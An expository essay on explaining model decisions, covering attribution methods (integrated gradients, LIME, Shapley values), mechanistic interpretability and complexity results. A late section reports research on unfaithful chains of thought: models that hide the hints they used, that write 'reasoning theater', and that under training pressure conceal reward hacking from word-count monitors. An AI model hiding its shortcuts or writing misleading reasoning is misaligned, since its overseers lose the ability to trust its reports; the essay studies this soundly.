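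The attributions also depend on the route. If we gave the applicant her house first and her guarantor second, the sum would rise only during the second step, and the guarantor would get all the credit. With a straight line, we don't have to choose an order, but the line passes through inputs that can't exist, such as an applicant with 0.7 of a house. If we replace h2 with relu(2·x3 + x4 - 2), the new unit gives the same value as the old one for all sixteen possible applicants. But the integrated gradients become (0, 0, 0.67, 0.33), because the two networks give different outputs for some of the fractional inputs along the line.

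This is consistent with implementation invariance, the axiom that models computing the same function must get the same scores, because the two networks differ at fractional inputs. An applicant would still be surprised to learn that her house counted twice as much as her guarantor in one network and the same in the other.

### LIME

LIME, from 2016, fits a surrogate to the model near one input. The program generates variants of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. For a linear surrogate, it chooses the w's that minimise

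```
Σ π(z) × (F(z) - w0 - w1·k1 - ... - wn·kn)²  +  a penalty for complexity
```

The sum runs over the variants z. The weight π(z) says how much a variant counts, and ki is 1 if the variant keeps the original value of feature i and 0 if not. The scores are w1 to wn. Besides F, the user must choose how to generate the variants, how fast their weight falls with distance, and how simple the surrogate must be. (LIME normally draws the variants at random, so two runs can differ slightly.)

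With only sixteen possible inputs, we can use them all and leave out the penalty. If a variant counts one-ninth as much for each feature changed, the scores for the 0/1 output are about (0.02, -0.17, 0.82, 0.82). If all sixteen inputs count equally, the scores are (0.375, -0.375, 0.375, 0.375), and her high debts seem to matter as much as her house. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the applicant, the scores approach (0, 0, 1, 1). Each set of scores correctly gives the weights of the linear model that best imitates the network over a particular neighbourhood.

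Even the best-fitting surrogate may approximate the network poorly. With equal weighting, the surrogate gives 0.4375 both to (1,1,0,0), whom the network approves, and to (1,0,1,0), whom it refuses. Two advantages are enough for a loan only when they come from the same pair, and no sum of separate contributions can express that condition.

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and takes it for a bee. He would accept that it was a spider only if he learned that it had both eight legs and no wings. It isn't clear whether his belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, and a linear model can represent only one of these possibilities.

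### Shapley values

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a widely used tool from 2017, treats the features as players. It needs a value v(S) for every set of features S, and usually takes the average of F when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary over some background data. The Shapley value of feature i is

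```
Σ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  ×  ( v(S with i) - v(S) )
```

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and n is the number of features.

The factorials average each feature's credit over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. For each order, we start with nothing known about the applicant, reveal her features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the average output. If the background is all sixteen inputs and F is the 0/1 output, then in the order x1, x3, x2, x4 the average goes from 7/16 to 5/8, 3/4, 1/2 and finally 1. So in this order her income gets 3/16, her house 1/8, her debts -1/4 and her guarantor 1/2.

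There are 24 orders. Her income gets 3/16 in the six orders where it comes first, and 1/8 in the four where it comes second after the house or the guarantor. It gets nothing in the other fourteen, because by then either her debts or both halves of the second pair are already known. The average is 13/192. Doing the same for the other features gives

```
(13, -27, 61, 61) / 192
```

These scores add up to 108/192, or 9/16, which is the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 7/16. The house's score of 61/192 means that learning about the house raises the expected output by about 0.32, on average over all orders.

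*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that only Shapley values satisfy three axioms. Local accuracy requires the scores and the starting average to add up to the output. Missingness requires an absent feature to have a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every case, that feature's score must not fall. The Shapley values are unique only for a given value function v, and the axioms do not determine which v to use.

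### Where the differences come from

For the same applicant and network, integrated gradients assigned zero to x1 and x2, but Shapley values did not. The table shows what happens when we vary the comparison and the number being explained.

| Method | F | Compared with | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | h1 + h2 | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
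| Shapley | h1 + h2 | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0/1 output | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley | h1 + h2 | all sixteen inputs | 0.125 | -0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 0/1 output | all sixteen inputs | 0.068 | -0.141 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.563 |
| Shapley | 0/1 output | (1,1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the all-zero input is the only comparison, the Shapley values of either F match the integrated gradients of h1 + h2. The 0/1 output itself has no useful slopes to integrate. The scores for x1 and x2 appear when we use the uniform background instead. Some applicants in that background have low debts, so a steady income raises the average and high debts lower it.

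The choice of F then changes the sizes of the scores. In h1 + h2, a complete first pair adds 1 even when the second pair is also complete, whereas the 0/1 output can't rise above 1. High debts therefore count more against her when F is the sum than when F is the decision. Every score in the last row is zero because the network approves both applicants, so there is no difference to divide.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of v. The marginal version replaces the unknown features with background values regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version uses only values consistent with the known ones. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, but real features depend on one another.

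Suppose a model uses only whether an applicant owns a house, and half of all applicants have both a house and a guarantor while the rest have neither. For a homeowner, the marginal version assigns 0.5 to the house and 0 to the guarantor. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each, because every applicant with a guarantor also has a house, so it credits a feature the model does not use. But the marginal version requires running the model on homeowners without guarantors, even though there are no such applicants.

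### Do Shapley values mislead people?

The applicant's income and debts are irrelevant features because they appear in no minimal sufficient reason for her approval, yet both have nonzero Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, regard this as a fundamental flaw. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that an irrelevant feature is never necessary to keep or change the prediction.

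Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, at least one input has an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. In 61.72%, at least one input has an irrelevant feature that outscores a relevant one. A function counts toward these percentages even if just one of its sixteen inputs is affected. By their totals, the second problem affects only about 10% of individual cases. Our applicant isn't one of them, because her house and guarantor still score highest.

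*Explainability is Not a Game*, the version published in 2024, has a more troubling example. A college uses a model to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban households, four for other arts students, and none for the rest. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one, yet its Shapley value is exactly 0. Her field of study gets -0.5 and her household 0.083.

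Her honours status gets a zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over every order in which we could learn her features. If we know nothing else about her, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1. If we already know that she studies science, the same fact raises it from 0.5 to 1. If we change the predictions for the other arts students from four and seven to two and three, her honours status becomes the most important feature, at 0.278, although the predictions for honours students stay the same.

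The problem also occurs in published models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found that an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases for a decision tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 for a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe.

The same paper responds to critics who had objected that Shapley values and sufficient reasons may measure different things, so there's no reason to expect them to agree. It argues that a score is almost bound to mislead people if it gives zero to the only feature that matters and large values to features that don't. It also cites a 2010 claim by Strumbelj and Kononenko, who helped bring Shapley values into machine learning, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

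"No influence" has two meanings here, and each side is right about one of them. The mathematical guarantee of a zero score covers only features that never change the average, whichever other features we already know. Learning her income changes the average from 7/16 to 5/8 when we know nothing else, so a nonzero score breaks no axiom. But if she asks why the lender approved her, she wants to know what her approval depended on, and it didn't depend on her income. The objection is therefore right about the mathematics, but it doesn't justify giving her the scores as reasons.

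Using a baseline doesn't resolve the problem either. With the all-zero baseline, this applicant's irrelevant features get zero, but with the baseline (1,1,1,1), her house and guarantor get zero as well. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* mentions early experiments in which baselines caused even more problems for yes-or-no classifiers.

The critics have since narrowed their complaint. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that one could fault the earlier examples for treating class labels as numbers. The critics have also built counterexamples from models that predict ordinary quantities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the choice of v rather than Shapley's formula. They set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. For (1,0,1,1) this gives scores of (0, 0,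 0.5, 0.5), and for (1,1,1,1) it gives each feature 0.25.

The drawback of this repair is that the new v gives 0 to every insufficient set, even one that makes approval very likely. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) acknowledge in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that insufficient sets can carry useful information, and propose other scores that take them into account.

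The change can make a large difference to the rankings. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) compares the rankings from SHAP with those from a tool based on the new v on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same top features in the same order and 0 means no overlap, the average was 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, 0.05 for coil2000, and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. The new tool checks whether a set of features is sufficient only within a sample of inputs, so its scores depend on the sample. The comparison shows that the two tools rank features differently, but not that the new ranking is better for a network that classifies digits.

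### How much do the methods disagree?

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem, in which attribution methods give different explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So someone who switched methods could easily get a different list of the most important features.

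Researchers have since found disagreement within single methods. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies networks that detect floods in satellite radar images. One way to explain these networks is occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how much the output changes. The scores depend on the details of how one covers it, so two people can both use occlusion and report different results.

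Attributions also depend on the model class. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) compared models with the same predictions across 24 datasets. Models of the same class tended to get similar attributions, but pairs from different classes, such as a tree-based model and a linear one, agreed much less. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models with matching predictions have matching explanations. This can happen because models that make the same predictions on a dataset can differ elsewhere, as our two versions of h2 do.

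*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how methods fill in missing features and how they divide the effects of features that work together. It then looks for regions of the feature space where the explanations agree. Comparing our applicant only with others who have high debts shows why this might help. Among those eight inputs, f depends only on the house and the guarantor. The Shapley values of the 0/1 output become (0, 0, 0.375, 0.375), so the features that don't affect f in this group now score zero. But we have to tell her that the comparison covers only applicants with high debts, or the scores will again seem to apply to everyone.

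Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, and propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each one. This seems right when the methods are meant to measure different things. But a score is still wrong if it fails to measure what it is meant to, and researchers can test for that.

### Scores and changes

Even with a correct score, an applicant may not know what would happen if something changed. A counterfactual explanation gives this information directly, for example that the lender would have refused her without the house. Subtracting the house's Shapley value from her output gives 0.68, but the network's output without the house would be 0. For the input (1,1,1,1), each feature has a Shapley value of 0.14 against the uniform background, although losing any one of them would not change the output.

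Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a simplified model can serve as a do-it-yourself kit for answering such questions, provided that its users know where it is reliable. LIME's surrogates for our applicant show why that condition matters. If we read a value of at least 0.5 as an approval, the surrogate that weights all sixteen inputs equally wrongly predicts that she would lose the loan if she lost her income. The surrogate that gives more weight to close neighbours gets this right but, like the house-and-guarantor rule from earlier, is wrong about what would happen if she sold her house and paid off her debts.

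## What would explain how a neural network reaches its answer?

A list of scores relates a network's inputs to its output but leaves out the computation in between. For the small network that computes f, that computation has a short description: h1 and h2 each detect one complete pair of advantages, and either is enough for approval. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for descriptions like this in networks that nobody wired by hand, such as the language models behind chatbots.

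In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, concerning the network itself and not the software around it. It must be ontic, referring to things that exist inside the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, making predictions that could fail. The account of h1 and h2 meets all four conditions. A LIME surrogate for the same network fails the second and third, because its weights don't correspond to anything the network computes on the way to its answer.

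### Matching the outputs or matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The rule list for f is behaviourally faithful to the network, since they give the same output on all sixteen inputs. But a program that follows the list stops at the first rule that applies, so for (1,1,1,1) it never checks the house or the guarantor, whereas the network still computes h2 = 1.

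The theory of causal abstraction turns this comparison into an experiment. We write the explanation as a small algorithm, pair each of its variables with a separate part of the network, and check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing its partner. Here are two algorithms that both compute f:

```
A:  P1 = x1 and x2
    P2 = x3 and x4
    output = P1 or P2

B:  P1 = x1 and x2
    R  = x3 and x4 and not P1
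    output = P1 or R
```

In A, P2 records whether the second pair is complete. In B, R records whether the second rule of the list applied, which also requires that the first rule did not apply. We pair h2 with P2 in A and with R in B.

An interchange intervention involves two applicants, b and s. We run the network on b but give h2 the value it has for s. Then we do the same with the paired variable V in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which they agree:

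```
share of pairs (b, s) for which
  network(b, with h2 as it is for s) = algorithm(b, with V as it is for s)
```

Sixteen possible applicants make 256 ordered pairs. A agrees with the network on all of them, and B on 244, or 95%. If we copy h2's value from the run for (1,1,1,1) into the run for (0,0,0,0), the network approves an applicant with no advantages. B predicts a refusal, because R is 0 for (1,1,1,1). So B misdescribes what h2 does, even though it predicts the network's output correctly for every applicant when no values are swapped.

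Large networks have far too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample. Someone who tried twenty random pairs here would have about a 38% chance of finding no error in B. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction requires an exact match, which makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to judge. Most explanations of large networks are much further from perfect than B, which is wrong in only one respect.

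### Features and sparse autoencoders

Variables are easy to pair with h1 and h2 because each unit stands for something a person can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for whether a network's activations (the values its units take for a given input) represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the network treats an input as having the property when the input lacks it.

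The unit h2 passes all three tests. It equals 1 exactly when the applicant has both a house and a guarantor. Setting it to 0 makes the network deny applicant (1,0,1,1) a loan, and setting it to 1 makes the network grant one to (0,0,0,0). The second test matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. For example, if we added a unit that detected applicants with both an income and a house, but gave it a weight of zero in the output, we could read that property from the unit even though it had no effect on any decision.

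Units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. For example, a network might store h1 and h2 mixed together in two units:

```
p = 2·h1 + h2
q = h1 + 2·h2
```

Each unit now responds to both pairs. The network has lost no information, but a complete first pair now shows up as the combination (2,1) and a complete second pair as (1,2). Researchers call such combinations directions. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations a as a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

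```
z  = relu(W·a + b)
a' = D·z + c
minimise  |a - a'|²  +  λ × (sum of the strengths in z)
```

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W, b, D and c, and the columns of D are the directions. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much weight training gives to keeping the strengths low.

With room for two features, a sparse autoencoder could recover h1 and h2 from the mixed units. With room for three, it would score better by its own standard if it added a separate feature, in the direction (1,1), for applicants who have both pairs complete. If all the directions have the same length, this lowers the total strength for such an applicant from about 4.5 to 4.2. The third feature would result from the autoencoder's penalty on total strength, because the network doesn't treat these applicants specially and only adds up the two pairs.

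Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that theory enters every explanation. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they favour a variant of the autoencoder that measures an explanation's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write it down, instead of by how few features are active. They report that this avoids unwanted splitting of features, gives a principled way to choose how many features to use and makes the explanation unique.

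A feature that an autoencoder isolates may mean nothing to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for features that affect a model's behaviour but that people could never understand. They conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant, and acknowledge that they give no argument for this. If they are wrong, even a complete mechanistic explanation of a network might be no use to us.

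### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is meant to explain how the network gets from one feature to the next, which the features alone don't show. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network with at least one path from an input to an output. A circuit's error is the share of inputs for which its output, when it runs alone, differs from the full network's. The circuit from x3 and x4 through h2 has an error of 3/16 over all applicants but zero over the twelve who lack a complete first pair, so whether it is a good circuit depends on whose approvals we want to explain.

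Even with no error, a circuit can leave out something important. The route through h2 gives the right output for (1,1,1,1). If we now remove h2, nothing is left of the circuit and it outputs 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because h1 is intact. Circuit researchers therefore add two requirements, where F measures performance, C is the circuit and M is the whole model:

```
complete:  for every set K of parts of C,
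           |F(C without K) - F(M without K)| is small

minimal:   for every part v of C, there is a set K of other parts of C with
           |F(C without K and v) - F(C without K)| large
```

For (1,1,1,1), a complete circuit must include both hidden units. It is also minimal, because removing h1 makes a difference once h2 is removed. The requirements often conflict in large networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always satisfy them all.

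All these tests remove or replace part of a network, and the result can depend on how we do it. Suppose we add a unit c to the network for f that always equals 1, and raise the threshold so that the output is 1 when h1 + h2 + c is at least 1.5. If we set c to 0, the output for (1,0,1,1) changes from 1 to 0 and she is denied the loan, which makes c look important to her case. If we instead replace c with its value for another applicant, nothing changes, because c is 1 for every applicant.

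Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found units like this in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected units to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random units had almost no effect. By the usual standard, this shows that the selected units mattered. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model relied on the units, but there was no sign that they held information specific to one capital, such as Paris.

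A second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Researchers at the company Goodfire had prompted the experiment by showing that removing 18 units from a larger model changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz copied the values of twelve units from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the two-step question. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying twelve random units never did.

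Not all twelve units were needed. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no unit in common could each change the answer. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz therefore does not claim that the units encode only the intermediate answer.

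### Which explanation is better?

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their answers to neural networks, listing properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They call these explanatory virtues and define many of them by formula. For an explanation E:

```
accuracy       =  P(data known when E was devised | E)
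fruitfulness   =  P(new data | E)
hard to vary:     E is at a local maximum of  log(accuracy) - k(E)
```

Here k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. This counts against algorithm B even without an interchange test, because B is A with the words "and not P1" added, and deleting those words makes B simpler without making its outputs less accurate.

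On these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find sparse autoencoders reasonably accurate and open to refutation, but too easy to adjust. Some features have little effect on what the model does next, so a researcher can change them freely, and can always add more. Circuits do better on causes because researchers test them by intervening. But researchers usually explain one task at a time, and they have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain or for connecting the circuits for related tasks.

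A compact proof tests an explanation produced by another method. A researcher converts the explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the network's accuracy, and a better explanation gives a higher limit, a shorter proof or both. The version of f with ten pairs of features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and without an explanation we would have to run the network on all of them to be sure that it was always right. If we know that each hidden unit detects one complete pair, we need only check the four possible cases for each of the ten units, forty checks in total, and then note that the sum passes 0.5 exactly when at least one unit equals 1.

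Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and because a vague or false account of the mechanism rarely yields an informative limit. But nobody yet knows how to obtain informative limits for much larger models.

### Two explanations of one network

Researchers have already had to choose between rival mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both studied networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example two reshufflings of five objects done one after the other. The first team concluded that the networks represent each reshuffling as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The second concluded that the networks sort the reshufflings into families called cosets and work with those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that both explanations seemed valid for the same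 model, although they contradict each other.

Wu and colleagues (2024) pointed out the conflict, proposed a third account meant to bring the other two closer together, and tested it with a compact proof. This approach is sensible because each team may have described part of the mechanism correctly. But it assumes that a better test will eventually rule out all but one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues checked this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every test input, and could interpret each as a system of logic gates in 536 different ways on average.

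One unit can have several readings. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the unit's value is x1 + x2, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone who sets the threshold for "true" between 0 and 1 will read the unit as "x1 or x2", and someone who sets it between 1 and 2 will read it as "x1 and x2". Each choice limits the possible readings of the next layer but usually leaves several, so the number of possible readings multiplies from layer to layer.

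Interchange tests did not identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on the same network, and both passed, with 159 ways in total to match them to the network's units with perfect interchange accuracy. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. This gives slight reason to expect fewer explanations in large models, which have to perform many tasks, but the experiments were all on tiny networks or the last few layers of a larger one.

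*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a real language model, GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". The researchers looked for small sub-networks that could do this with every other connection cut. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both sub-networks scored 100%, and each used about 4% of the connections. They shared 96 connections out of 2,351, roughly what one would expect by chance.

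Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and prove that low-overlap circuits arise naturally under mild assumptions about how networks store information. Their results are strong evidence against presenting a circuit as the only mechanism for a task, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses both sub-networks. When they cut the first sub-network and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though nearly all of the second was still in place. Either the few shared connections are vital or the rest of the model interferes with the second sub-network, so what a sub-network can do alone is a poor guide to what it does within the full model.

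A circuit can also matter to a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. When the circuits consisted of large components, removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. These circuits shared most of their components, which seem to perform general functions that many tasks need. Circuits made of individual units overlapped only between closely related tasks, so describing circuits at this finer level may be more informative.

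Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless. The applicant (1,1,1,1) qualifies on either pair, so h1 and h2 are each enough for her approval, just as she has two minimal sufficient reasons. An account that mentions both is more complete than one that mentions only one. Reading the same unit as "or" and as "and" is not harmless, because the two readings can't both describe what it computes.

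Méloux and colleagues suggest that even explanations that really conflict may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. This view suits an engineer who wants to repair a network, but it won't satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a trained network contains one ideal explanation that researchers should try to extract. The experiments don't refute that claim, but they show that current tests can't identify the ideal explanation. Choosing the simplest candidate may not solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained in their networks when they selected for simplicity.

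### Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

Many language models now give an account of their working before they answer by writing out a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this as a system-level explanation because it comes from running the model repeatedly to produce text, so it falls outside their definition of a mechanistic explanation. The text can still be one of the causes of the answer, since the model processes each word it has written before choosing the next, but it may omit other causes.

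Researchers look for omissions by putting a hint in the question that points to a particular answer, then checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hint. For some types of hint, they mentioned it as little as 25% of the time.

Models that reason at length write out their thinking and then an answer for the user, and the two can differ sharply. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a user who saw only its answers would not have known that the hints played a part.

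The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to decide whether a text was faithful. The overall rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the texts and 82.6% when a combination of pattern-matching and another model did. The results differed most for hints that rely on the model's tendency to please the user. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so even a perfect count of mentions would not measure faithfulness exactly.

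*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning a model produces when it gives opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, without using hints. After removing the parts that stated what the answer was based on, the study found that the remaining text was 96% as similar as in pairs where the model gave the same answer twice. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. For the other models, most of the text could not explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other, because it was much the same for both answers.

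Researchers can also use each kind of explanation to check the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study of "reasoning theater". The researchers read models' activations and found that some models had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

Training can make a chain of thought less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) introduces Google's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. Google analysed a small training run, outside any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). It looked for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

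During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the decline.

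Someone who monitored this model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. The chain of thought still had some value, since almost two-thirds of the model's hacks appeared in it at the end. But the absence of a shortcut from the chain of thought was now much weaker evidence that the model had not taken one.

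## Are explanations harder to compute for some models than for others?

A program can reduce a tree's path to a minimal reason in a fraction of a second, but Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network only because the network was tiny. Barceló and colleagues propose using such differences to define interpretability. They call one model class more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for models in the first class. The ranking of two classes can therefore change with the question.

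### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists classify questions by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here is a model and a case to explain. Barceló and colleagues use these classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which a program can quickly confirm a "yes", given the right evidence. "Could three changes reverse this decision?" is in NP, because anyone who names the changes can prove it by running the model once.
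- coNP contains those for which a program can quickly confirm a "no". "Is this set of features a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because one counterexample shows that it isn't.
- Σ2, the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions about whether some choice works in every case. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five features?" has this form. Someone has to choose the five, and then no values of the other features may change the output.
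- #P contains counting questions, such as how many completions give the output 1.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that no program can answer an NP-complete question in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that they differ.

Barceló and colleagues compare free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may merge. No path may test a feature twice. The ten-pair version of f needs 2,046 tests as a tree but only 20 as a diagram, because all the branches on which a pair has failed can lead to the same next test. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs 1 if its weighted total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network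 with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest changes that alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | P | Σ2-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If P differs from NP, every problem marked P is easier than the other problems in its row. We need the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ2 to conclude that smallest reasons are harder to find for networks than for trees.

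### Trees and linear models each have an advantage

A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, but a minimal reason need not be the smallest, which is the one with the fewest features. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a house, 3 for a guarantor, 2 for a steady income and 2 for low debts, and approves anyone with at least 6. For an applicant with all four, the last three features guarantee 7 points without the house, and dropping any one of them would guarantee fewer than 6. That reason is therefore minimal, but the house and the guarantor also guarantee 7 points with only two features.

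For a perceptron, a greedy method always finds a smallest reason. It ranks the features by how many points the applicant could lose if each were left free, and fixes them in that order until the guaranteed score reaches the threshold. Here it fixes the house, which guarantees 4 points, and then the guarantor. No set of the same size can guarantee a higher score than the top-ranked features, because each feature contributes the same number of points whatever the others are.

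In a tree, the value of fixing one feature can depend on which others we fix. Barceló and colleagues prove that this makes the problem hard, using a puzzle we can state in terms of fire stations. Some towns are linked by one-way roads that never form a loop, and every town needs its own station or a road from a town that has one. Finding the fewest stations is NP-complete. We can build a tree with one feature per town, equal to 1 if the town has a station. The tree checks the towns in order, starting with those at the ends of the roads. At the first town without a station, it checks the towns with a road to it, and outputs 1 if any of them has a station and 0 otherwise. If every town has a station, the tree outputs 1.

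A sufficient reason for that last output is a set of stations that guarantees a 1 regardless of which other towns have stations. Any other town could be the first without a station, so the fixed stations must cover them all. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient reasons for trees would therefore also solve the puzzle.

Counting is easier for trees than for perceptrons. Each leaf of a tree covers a known number of inputs, so we only have to add up the inputs covered by leaves with output 1. In the tree for f, these leaves cover 4, 1 and 2 inputs, for a total of 7. For a perceptron, we have to count the combinations of points that reach the threshold. In the lender's points scheme, eight of the sixteen do, but with many features and very large weights, no fast way to count them is known.

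However, this advantage of trees depends on the perceptron's weights and on whether the count must be exact. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in an ordinary bank scorecard, a program can find the count quickly by keeping a running table of how many combinations produce each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can quickly approximate the count for any perceptron as closely as one likes.

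All four questions are hard to answer for networks because a network can compute any logical formula. The unit relu(x1 + x2 - 1) computes "x1 and x2", and other units can compute "or" and "not". Any question that is hard for formulas is therefore also hard for networks. For instance, the empty set is a sufficient reason for a network's output exactly when the output never changes. Checking this is at least as hard as checking whether a formula is always true, which is coNP-complete.

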